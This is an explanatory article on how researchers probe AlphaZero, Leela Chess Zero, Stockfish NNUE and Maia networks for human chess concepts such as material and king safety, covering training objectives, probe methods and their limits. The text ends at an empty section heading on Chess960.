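# Human-interpretable concepts inside chess and Go value networks

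## How a chess or Go network puts a value on a position

The best chess and Go programs judge a position with a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers that turns a description of the board into an estimate of how the game will end. AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo learn to estimate this by playing millions of games against themselves. No one programs in the rule that a queen is worth more than a rook, or that an exposed king is a danger. Researchers have looked inside the trained networks for concepts such as material (the total worth of each side's remaining pieces), king safety and mobility, and for concepts that human players lack. The rules of chess and Go define winning exactly, so researchers can compare any concept they find in a network with what training rewarded.

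A program has to estimate a position's value because it cannot play every line out to the end. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) illustrates the difference between searching and evaluating with a textbook attack in which White gives up a bishop for a pawn next to the black king. Before the attack, material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space. Searching through Black's replies shows that White either checkmates or wins material. Most searches don't reach such a clear result, so the program has to stop after some number of moves and assign a value to an unfinished position.

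### From the board to two outputs

Most of the networks that researchers have studied are modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained separate copies for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using the same algorithm for each and no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. The chess copy learned from 44 million games against itself, and the Go copy learned from 21 million.

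The program writes a chess position as a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes. Twelve planes mark where each kind of piece stands, six for the side to move and six for the opponent, and two more record repetitions of the position. The program adds the same fourteen planes for each of the seven preceding half-moves, which makes 112. Seven constant planes for the colour to move, the castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress bring the total to 119. When Black is to move, the program turns the board round so that the input always shows the game from the mover's side. For Go, the program uses only 17 planes, each 19×19, with two for the stones at each of eight time-steps and one for the colour to play.

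*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose trunk has 20 layers, built from residual blocks. Each layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, 16,384 in all. Researchers look for human concepts in these numbers, which are called activations. A residual block passes its input through two convolutions, each of which recomputes a square's numbers from those of the square itself and its eight neighbours. The block then adds the result to its original input and sets negative values to zero. Each layer therefore revises the previous layer's description of the position instead of starting afresh.

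Two small sub-networks, called heads, take the last layer's activations as input. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. In chess, it covers 4,672 moves, 73 from each square, and the program removes the illegal ones. The value head gives a single number v, from −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) to 1 (a certain win).

### What training rewards

Training starts from random parameters. The program plays itself, and when a game ends the rules supply its result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Using positions from these games, Silver and colleagues adjust the parameters θ so as to reduce

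loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the result of the game. In the second term, **p** is the policy head's output and π is how the program's search divided its visits among the available moves. This term is smallest when the two distributions match, so the policy head learns to predict which moves the search will favour. The third term, a constant c times the sum of the squared parameters, keeps the parameters small.

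The squared error settles what v means. Imagine a position from which self-play games end in a win with probability W, a draw with probability D and a loss with probability L. The average penalty is W(1 − v)² + Dv² + L(1 + v)², and it reaches its minimum at v = W − L. With 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses the best output is 0.3, although no game ever ends with a result of 0.3. The value is an expectation, and the full expression has to say which games the expectation runs over:

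V(s) = E[z | s, self-play]

Under perfect play, every chess position has one of three exact values (win, draw or loss), and Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that the starting position is a draw. AlphaZero's own games are not perfect. In the training runs of McGrath and colleagues, the program ran 800 simulations per move, picked its first thirty half-moves partly at random, and added noise to the policy's probabilities for variety. Some positions are draws with best play but easy for one side to lose. The network will value these positions above or below zero, the value of a draw, and this is correct because it is trained to predict the results of imperfect games.

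Some of the results used in training come from unfinished games. In 80% of games, McGrath and colleagues let the program resign as soon as the value head put its expected score at 5% or less. Resigned games enter training as losses based on the value head's own estimate. The other 20% of games are played to the end. If the network wrongly rates some kind of position as lost, comparatively few games can correct it.

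Few middlegame positions occur more than once, so the network cannot store an average result for each one. It has to generalize from positions that share some property with the current one. This is the basic reason to expect its activations to represent properties such as material or king safety.

### Wins, draws and losses as separate outputs

A single number doesn't show how likely a draw is. An output of 0 could mean that each side wins half the time or that the game is a certain draw. This is hardly a problem in Go, where draws are rare. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, estimated the probability of winning.

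Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero for chess. Its developers replaced the single number with three probabilities, for a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L), that add up to 1. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) dates the change to February 2019, and all Leela networks since July 2019 have this output. Training the output uses a different penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The search still requires one number per position. The simplest conversion, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, is Q = W − L, the same quantity that AlphaZero's v estimates.

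Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a sample line of engine output with win, draw and loss figures of 395, 324 and 281 per thousand. Q is then 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114. On the tournament scale, where a draw earns half a point, the expected score is 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557. The same page compares two drawn games from an engine championship that could not be distinguished by expected score alone. In one, Stockfish, Leela's main rival, showed an evaluation of 0.0 from move 22, while Leela's draw probability stayed below one half until move 50. In the other, Leela's output indicated a dead draw from early on.

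### How search uses the value

During play the value head's output for the current position does not choose the move. The program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one new position at a time. Starting from the position on the board, it follows moves down the tree, and at each step it takes the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average value found so far below that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, N is its number of visits, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. The second part favours moves with a high P at first and shrinks as their visits increase. When the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the value in the average of every position along the path. After a fixed number of rounds, the program plays the most-visited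 move.

If the search reaches checkmate or a draw by rule, the program scores the position by the rules instead of using the network. An engine's displayed evaluation near the end of a game can therefore include exact results, and it may be considerably more accurate than the value head's first estimate. This is one reason McGrath and colleagues left the search aside. They wanted to study the "intuitive" part of AlphaZero's chess rather than the true value of a position.

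Silver and colleagues argue that averaging evaluations over a large search tree also makes a flawed value head usable, because errors in different directions tend to cancel. The older method, alpha-beta search, assumes the best reply at every turn and so passes the largest errors to the top of the tree. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In a 100-game match between them, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

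### Leela's transformer

Convolutions suit Go, where neighbouring points matter most. They suit chess less well, because a queen can give mate from across the board and a convolution moves information only one square at a time. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) attributes the older networks' trouble with ideas that involve distant squares to this design. The project has since switched to a transformer, the kind of network used in language models.

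*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version. Each of the 64 squares is a token, the unit that in a language model would be a piece of a word. Each token enters the network as 112 numbers, which encode the piece on that square now and at seven earlier moments, plus details such as repetitions and castling rights. In every layer, an operation called attention computes, for each square, a weight for every other square, and mixes in information from all of them according to those weights. This lets one corner affect the opposite corner in a single step. The newest design adds a term to these weights, computed from a compressed summary of the whole board. In one part of the network, this term corresponds to many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly to king moves late in the game.

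The main network has 15 such layers and 191 million parameters. Its value head averages the final activations over all 64 squares and converts the average into win, draw and loss probabilities. Its policy head scores every pair of starting and destination squares. Monroe and colleagues trained the network on stored games from an earlier self-play run. The full engine was more than 100 Elo points stronger with it than with a convolutional network of similar size (a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%). Every activation belongs to a square, which is the network's main attraction for anyone who wants to study its internals. The slightly older network T82, the subject of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), has the same layout, with 15 layers and 768 numbers per square.

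Some of these networks are trained to predict more than the game's result. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave theirs three value heads. One predicts the result, another the search's estimate during self-play, and the third a moving average of the estimates over the next few moves. The extra targets speed up learning, and they also shift the activations towards the search's estimates, which can differ from the result. The idea of adding targets came from Go, where KataGo's network also has additional outputs.

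### Stockfish, by hand and by network

For a long time Stockfish evaluated positions with a hand-written formula, φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a list of features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and w is their weights. The formula was reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first played out captures and checks. Version 8, from 2016, reports separate scores for material, imbalance, pawns, each type of piece, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, and these scores have become standard labels for human chess knowledge. In August 2020 the developers added NNUE, a small neural network fast enough for an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, it takes basic inputs and trains on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so it first learned to predict an engine's score rather than the result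 of a game. The developers removed the hand-written formula, by then about 250 Elo points weaker, in August 2023, according to a Stockfish wiki passage quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*.

### Concepts and objectives

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to each position. For example, "has a bishop pair" is a concept with the values 1 and 0. Material difference is also a concept. It is the total piece value of the player to move minus the opponent's, with the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The definition does not refer to any network, so researchers test separately whether a given network encodes a concept. They usually do this with linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict the concept from the network's activations.

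The objective is the quantity that training rewards, in this case the result of the game. Training rewards the value head for predicting this result accurately, not for winning, so an output of −1 in a lost position is a perfect score. The system plays to win because the search favours moves that lead to high values and the policy head imitates the search.

An instrumental concept is a property that an evaluator uses only because it helps to predict or bring about the result. Material is the obvious candidate. AlphaZero's loss does not include it, so if the network computes it, the likely reason is that the side with more material usually wins. Programmers put material into Stockfish's formula by hand, but even there they tuned its weight to make the engine win more games.

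A network's value for a side can fall even as that side's material balance improves, as in a position that Monroe and Chalmers discuss. Leela, playing Black, could push a pawn and trap a white rook. Their largest network gave Black 40.3% wins, 54.1% draws and 5.6% losses, a Q of 0.347. They then removed a white pawn, which put Black further ahead in material but let the rook escape, and Q fell to 0.119. This is one position, chosen by the network's developers to illustrate its style, so it shows only that the value is not simply a count of material. It doesn't show how heavily the network relies on material in other positions. Training penalises errors only in positions that self-play reaches, and in most of those the side with more material wins. A value head that treated material as good in itself would incur little extra loss there, so it would be hard to detect from the training loss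 alone.

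## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

Two networks can reach the same training loss by computing different things, so finding out whether AlphaZero computes material or king safety requires examining its activations. McGrath and colleagues did this with linear probes. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saved copies of the network along the way, and tested the copies for well over a hundred human concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers and world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, judged games between some of the saved versions before seeing the probes' results.

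### How the probe works

Probing needs a label for every position, and McGrath and colleagues took some of their labels from Stockfish 8. For threats, for example, the engine calculates a score for each side, and they used the difference, adjusted for the phase of the game. They also wrote code to label 116 concepts of their own, most of them narrower, such as forks, pins, contested files and details of pawn structure.

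The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, they sampled 100,000 positions for training the probes, 30,000 for tuning them and 30,000 for testing them. For yes/no concepts, they balanced the samples so that half the positions had the property. This left rare concepts with fewer training positions, though never fewer than 50,363. Using human games kept the positions fixed. AlphaZero's own games change as the program improves, so a probe's score might change only because the positions had. However, the scores describe positions that humans reach, which may differ from the ones AlphaZero learned from.

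To build one probe, the researchers run every position through one saved network and record the 16,384 activations that one block produces. Call this list of numbers **z**. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

ĉ = **w**ᵀ**z** + b

Here ĉ is the probe's estimate of the concept c, **w** is the list of weights and b is a constant. The network's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers adjust only **w** and b, so as to minimise

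(1/N) Σₙ (ĉₙ − cₙ)² + λ‖**w**‖₁ + λ|b|

over the N training positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a constant λ. Statisticians call this an L1 penalty. With 16,384 adjustable weights, a probe could fit accidents of its training positions, and the penalty discourages this by pushing most weights to exactly zero. The researchers tried three values of λ (0.003, 0.006 and 0.01) and used the tuning positions to choose between them. For yes/no concepts, the probe converts its sum into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

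The score of a probe is its r² on the 30,000 test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A probe that always answered with the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is still half the concept's standard deviation. For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers minus 1, which puts guessing at 0.

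The researchers repeated this for every concept, every block and every saved network. They plotted each concept's scores against depth in the network and training time, and called the result a what-when-where plot.

### What a high score means

A probe can't find anything in the activations that wasn't already in the board position. For example, whether a king is in check follows entirely from where the pieces stand. The general result in information theory is the data processing inequality. If a network computes **z**₁ from the input and then **z**₂ from **z**₁, then **z**₂ contains at most as much information about the input as **z**₁ does.

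A network can change how easy information is to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains as much information as the original but is useless to someone looking at it. A linear probe is a limited observer because it can only multiply numbers by weights and add them up. If it can recover a concept from block 10 but not from the input, the first ten blocks have turned piece placements into something close to that concept. The researchers relate r² to predictive V-information, a formal measure that counts only the information a restricted kind of observer can use. For linear observers, this measure is proportional to the r² of the best linear predictor.

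McGrath and colleagues compare their probes with two baselines. The first is a probe trained on the raw input instead of on activations. A concept that scores highly there is easy to read from the board, so finding it in the network doesn't show that the network learned it. The second baseline uses a network with random parameters, from before any training. It is needed because each block has 16,384 numbers and the input has 7,616, and spreading a position over more numbers can by itself make a concept easier to separate. Every what-when-where plot includes both baselines, the raw input at depth zero and the random network at training step zero. In many of the plots, scores are low for both, so McGrath and colleagues attribute the later rise to what the network has learned.

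The researchers also trained probes to predict a random number for each position. These scored zero everywhere, but the test is weak. Each position had its own random number and the test positions were new, so no probe could have done better except by luck. The result helps rule out faults in the procedure, but it doesn't measure how much of a concept a probe can compute from other information that is easy to read from the activations.

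Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder test for language models. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from a model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task by identifying each word and memorising its label, because the same words recur in new sentences. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached much of its accuracy on the real task by memorising.

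These numbers support the choice of a linear probe for AlphaZero, although even the linear probe memorised enough to reach 71.2% accuracy on random labels. They also complicate comparisons between layers. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang tested, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), so which layer better represents parts of speech depends on the measure. The what-when-where plots compare layers by accuracy alone. McGrath and colleagues didn't include a comparable control for chess, which would attach random labels to something that recurs from game to game, such as each arrangement of a king and its pawns.

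*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using control tasks for this. Fixed random labels can make a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because the model's activations may already contain what the control task requires. Low selectivity is best treated as a warning about a probe's capacity, and it doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept.

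### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish 8's total score, the sum of all its hand-written terms, with an r² above 0.75 from block 10 onwards in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. This was among the more surprising successes. Early in training, r² was very low at every depth. It began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. AlphaZero never trained on a Stockfish evaluation or a human game, so the agreement must come from the game itself. However, a high r² for the total isn't evidence that the network represents every component. Material probably causes most of the variation in Stockfish's score, so a probe that captured material well and king safety badly could still predict the total well.

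Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. The network's choice of openings changed at nearly the same time. McGrath and colleagues found that the policy head gave all opening moves roughly equal probability for the first 25,000 steps. It then adopted the standard first moves with the king's pawn and the queen's pawn within about 30,000 steps, and the king's-pawn move alone took only about 10,000. Four classical replies to the king's pawn had 20% of the probability at the start, as expected when all twenty possible moves are equally likely, and 80% by step 60,000. The researchers suggest that the network could recognise good openings only once it had the right concepts. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with both changes resulting from a general improvement in the network.

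Within a trained network, probe scores usually rise over the first blocks and then stay flat from about block 10. The researchers infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that the later blocks either choose moves or compute features that their list of concepts doesn't cover. They also decomposed the activations without labels, and most of the features they found in the later layers remained unexplained.

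Concepts about immediate tactics, such as whether the side to move is in check or can capture the enemy queen, become readable gradually over the early blocks. This suggests that the network works out possible moves there. For one concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, probe accuracy keeps improving through the whole depth of the network. Because this concept depends on moves the other side might make, McGrath and colleagues take the result as evidence of at least one move of look-ahead inside the network, before any tree search begins. They connect this to the training loss, which rewards the policy head for predicting the outcome of a search and so indirectly for predicting consequences. A probe can't show whether the network computes the opponent's replies or recognises arrangements of pieces around a king that usually allow mate.

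For Stockfish's threats score, the probe's accuracy in well-trained networks peaks at an early block and then drops sharply. Over training, accuracy first rises as AlphaZero improves, then declines as it becomes stronger still. Even the peak is fairly low. AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish, or it may spread the information over many activations, which the L1 penalty discourages the probe from using. The researchers think the second explanation is at least partly right because narrower threat concepts, such as being able to take the queen, had high scores.

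When a linear probe's accuracy drops in later blocks, the network may have used the information for some further computation and then discarded it, or may still hold it in a form that the probe can't read. In both cases, the concept looks like an intermediate step that the policy and value heads don't use directly, since both take their input from the last block. Researchers who examine only the last layer, as is common, would miss the concept.

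The probes hardly detected some concepts. One is the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, which matters to human players because such pawns block the bishop. Its score was low even at its peak, and a few other concepts stayed near zero throughout. A disproportionate number of these concepts concern pawns. This may reflect something about AlphaZero, but the L1 penalty may again be the cause. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a concept about pawns may require many small weights, and each one increases the penalty. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence that a concept is absent than a high score is that it is present.

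### Three measures of material

Material is the concept that most people would look for first, and the study measured it in three ways that are easy to confuse.

The simplest measure adds up a player's pieces. McGrath and colleagues could read this total from the raw input and from every block at every point in training, which is unsurprising because the input has a separate plane for each kind of piece. They could read the difference between the two players' totals only after training, and more easily from deeper blocks.

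The penalty on the probe's weights explains why the probe recovers one side's total material from the input better than the difference between the two sides, even though the difference is just one total minus the other. To add up one side's material, the probe needs a weight of 1 on each square where a pawn can stand and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 on all 64 squares for the other pieces. The absolute weights sum to 1,328. The difference needs the same weights for both sides, 2,656 in total, so even the smallest λ of 0.003 adds roughly 8 to the quantity that the probe is minimising. A probe that always predicts the average difference has an error equal to the variance of the difference, which is less than 8 if leads are typically under three points. But one player's total falls from 39 points at the start of a game to a handful in many endgames, so its variance is large enough that using the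 weights reduces the error by more than the penalty they add.

A low score on the raw input therefore doesn't mean that a concept is hard to compute. Material difference, for example, is an exact linear function of the input. Training adds a compact version of it, which the probe can read with a few weights. The researchers also conclude that later blocks contain a specific evaluation of material, and that the probe isn't just adding up piece locations.

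Stockfish's material score combines a piece count with terms that depend on the position. Probes predict the middlegame version of this score best at an early block and less well in later ones, much as they do for the threats score. AlphaZero's later blocks thus keep the simple material balance accessible while moving away from Stockfish's way of scoring material.

Stockfish's imbalance score corrects for combinations of pieces, such as the extra value of having both bishops. Probes can predict it from AlphaZero's early blocks, but after 100,000 training steps they predict it less well from later blocks. McGrath and colleagues could not recover it from the final block at all, and it had almost no weight when they predicted the value head's output from Stockfish's terms. These results give some support to chess writers' earlier argument, based on AlphaZero's games, that it judges unequal material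 differently from Stockfish 8.

### The probe's largest mistakes

With an r² of 0.75, the probe and Stockfish can still disagree considerably. McGrath and colleagues examined these disagreements using the best probe for Stockfish's total score, at block 10 of the fully trained network. They looked at the test positions with the most extreme 0.05% of errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

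The likely reason, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis, is that the two engines search differently. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen in an exchange of queens, and White is about to take back. White is briefly a full queen behind, so Stockfish's evaluation formula would give White a terrible score, but Stockfish plays out the captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may use the network to evaluate a position halfway through the exchange, so the network's estimate has to account for the recapture. Twelve positions is a small sample, but the pattern holds in all of them, which is unlikely to be chance.

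If the hypothesis is right, the probe was marked wrong for predictions that were closer to the true state of the game than Stockfish's score was, because it made them from activations that already accounted for the next capture. An r² below 1 can therefore mean that the network computes a related and better concept than the labelled one. It can also mean that the network computes the labelled concept badly, and r² alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

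### A second network and a champion's opinion

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from different random parameters, repeated the probing, and found similar what-when-where plots. The concepts and the order in which they appear therefore seem to be stable, at least across two runs of the same design.

The networks' choice of moves was much less stable. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main third moves are bringing out a knight (the Berlin defence) and pushing the rook's pawn to attack White's bishop. Experts now consider them about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared networks from four training runs. Two gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, and the other two gave the pawn move probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%. Networks can evidently prefer very different openings even when probes find most of the same concepts in them.

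Kramnik assessed the same period of training from AlphaZero's games rather than its internals. Versions from four points in one run played each other in three pairings of 100 games each, and he described how the stronger version's play differed in each pairing.

| Training steps | Result for the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version has only a crude idea of material and loses pieces in complex exchanges |
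| 32,000 v 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The earlier version misjudges king safety, underestimating its opponent's attacks and overestimating its own |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version judges better which attacks will succeed, and can accept a sacrifice, defend and win |

The published figures for the last pairing add up to 80 games instead of 100, so that result may be unreliable. Kramnik also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger than its predecessor in every respect, and that the last two versions differed more in attacks than in positional play and endgames.

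Kramnik's account and the probes both indicate that a lot changes between 16,000 and 64,000 steps. His account also matches the order in which Stockfish's terms begin to help predict the value head's output, with material first and king safety later. Kramnik hadn't seen these results, so they can't have influenced him. But he was a co-author and the only judge, and he described games from only one run. Material is also what most human beginners learn first, so a strong player might expect this order in any improving program.

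Kramnik's evidence has an advantage over the probes because it concerns how AlphaZero plays. A probe shows that activations correlate with a concept, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A network may encode king safety in a form that a probe can detect but that has no effect on its moves or value estimates. When a version of AlphaZero stops playing unsound attacks, its calculation has changed, although the games alone don't show which activations are responsible.

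## What probes find in other chess engines

AlphaZero isn't publicly available, so outside researchers can't repeat the probing on the original network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of it on Leela Chess Zero's T30 networks, which anyone can download and which, like AlphaZero, have 20 residual blocks. They trained the same kind of probe for eight yes/no concepts on every block of 12 saved versions. The results closely resembled AlphaZero's. Probes could first detect whether the side to move was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Concepts about pawns, such as two pawns of one colour on the same file, were easier to read from earlier blocks.

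On smaller boards the match is less complete. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained one network on a 4×5 board and a larger network on a 6×6 board, again by self-play. In the 4×5 network, material advantage became readable first, followed by threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training and available checkmates after about 50. The researchers think material comes first because an untrained network wins mostly by accident, and the side with more pieces has more chances of an accidental checkmate.

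Hammersborg and Strümke also searched the 4×5 game completely and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Their network drew almost all its games, so it had apparently learned to play well, yet probes detected check only weakly at every stage of training. Either the network plays without representing check, a concept every human beginner has to learn, or it spreads the signal too thinly for a probe with an L1 penalty to detect well. In the 6×6 network, probes detected material advantage and available checkmates even before training. They attribute this to the network's size and to its residual connections, which carry the input forward. A high probe score for either concept after training is therefore poor evidence that the network learned it.

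### A network trained on engine evaluations

Stockfish's NNUE is less like AlphaZero, since it is shallow, has no policy head, and is trained on engine evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the version in Stockfish 14.1. All positions pass through the same first layer, then through one of eight small sub-networks, depending on how many pieces are left. The researchers probed only the input and output of the first layer because the computation splits after that.

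They used 100,000 positions to probe for the 13 terms of Stockfish's hand-written formula and for simpler properties, such as the difference in the number of rooks, isolated pawns, or control of an open file. Their probes used ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. Many small weights add little to this penalty, so it is better suited than the L1 penalty used to probe AlphaZero to finding concepts that a network spreads across many units.

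Pálsson and Björnsson plotted the probe scores instead of listing them. Every concept was easier to read after the first layer than from the input. The largest contrast they describe is between "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win, and "space", which measures safe squares in the centre. The probe score for winnable more than quadrupled, so it must have been below 0.25 on the input, while the probe score for space hardly changed. Probes could read material well at every stage of the game, but they read king safety and threats poorly.

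To relate the concepts to NNUE's evaluation, the researchers predicted its output from a weighted sum of the 13 terms. They then calculated each term's Shapley value, the r² it adds, averaged over the combinations of other terms it could join. They did the same for the hand-written formula.

| Term | Share of NNUE's evaluation | Share of the hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
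| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

The other seven terms have shares of 0.012 or less. Material has the largest share in both evaluations, but the published figures for NNUE are inconsistent. Pálsson and Björnsson put the r² of all 13 terms at less than 0.5. Shapley values should add up to this r², but the NNUE column adds up to about 0.75. The hand-written column adds up to 1.00, as it should. The classical terms explain either under half or about three quarters of the variance in NNUE's evaluation, depending on which figure is right.

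King safety's share in NNUE is less than a quarter of its share in the formula, but this doesn't mean that NNUE ignores the king. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage, and found that the formula often overrated an immediate rook or queen attack on the king, while NNUE was more realistic. A low probe score for Stockfish's king-safety term can therefore reflect a fault in the label, as with the probe errors in AlphaZero in positions where White could take a queen.

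NNUE also detected forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and upcoming pawn promotions without any search. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn such tactics without a policy head, whereas McGrath and colleagues had linked them to AlphaZero's training on search results. But NNUE was also trained on evaluations from searches, so its training targets reflected some look-ahead.

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) measured how much individual concepts matter to playing strength, which none of these scores do. The researchers retrained the network of Stockfish 15.1 six times, each time leaving out all positions with a particular concept, and played each retrained version against the normal one for 9,000 games. The version trained without positions where only one side has a bishop pair was 21.7 Elo points weaker. The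 drop for the knight pair was 10.0 points, although linear probes detected the two concepts about equally well. For having exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen because it should be irrelevant, the drop was 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. It rose to 0.83 when the researchers used the difference in probe accuracy between the normal and the retrained network, and to 0.92 with a small neural network as the probe. Six concepts are too few for precise correlations, and removing positions also removes anything else the network could have learned from them. Still, the bishop and knight pairs show that one concept can be twice as important as another that is equally readable.

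### Engines that imitate human players

Some networks, such as the Maia engines, learn to predict the moves of human players, including their mistakes. According to *Matilda* (2026), the original Maia has a separate network for each rating band, while Maia-2 handles all skill levels in one network. Maia-3 uses the Chessformer design.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* probes networks that imitate players of different strengths. The probes detected human concepts in these networks, and many concepts became easier to detect as the imitated skill level rose. Simple concepts were easiest to detect in early layers, while complex ones emerged in later layers.

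*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that skill level had almost no effect on probe accuracy within a single network, Maia-2. The study tested the network at 11 rating levels, with probes for 172 yes/no concepts such as threats to particular pieces, control of squares and king safety. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of the network's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied between ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others.

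Maia-2's design explains part of this stability. A convolutional network processes the board first, and the rating affects only the attention in the two blocks that follow. Any concept the convolutional network computes is therefore the same at every rating until it reaches those blocks. The original Maia's networks have separate parameters, so they can differ from the start. If the networks in *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also had separate parameters, the two results are compatible.

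Jiao and colleagues then took positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. They retrained only the final layer, which converts 1,024 activations into move scores, separately for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%. The activations at low ratings therefore already contained the information needed for better moves, in a form that a linear layer could use.

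However, the recovery depends partly on the researchers' choice of positions, because each version trained only on positions where one particular concept mattered. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained versions did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest ratings.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, asked where in Maia-3 the rating makes a difference. The version he used has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. Litman didn't use probes. He removed one head's output at a time and measured how much the score of a given move changed. Averaging over all heads gives the typical depth of the computation behind that move:

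depth = Σ (layer × change in score) / Σ (change in score)

As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, this depth increased at every step for moves that fork the king and queen. It rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Nearly half of the increase for knight forks came between 700 and 1000. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads grew four- to eightfold and accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500.

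Part of this shift isn't specific to forks, since quiet moves and outright blunders also came to depend on later layers, though less strongly. The shift was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so it doesn't seem to depend on how far ahead a player must look. Litman tested mainly one model size, but the result is a reason to be cautious about plots of concepts by layer, because a computation can move between layers while the network's parameters stay fixed.

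In Maia-2 and Maia-3, the imitated skill level mostly changes how the network predicts a move from the position. Maia-2 encodes a threat even when it predicts that a weak player will overlook it. A network can use the same concept to predict either the best move or a blunder, so finding the concept doesn't show which of the two the network was trained to predict. Testing whether imitation gives a network different concepts than self-play does would require running the same probes on two networks of the same design, one trained by each method.

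### Chess960 and the fading of concepts in late layers

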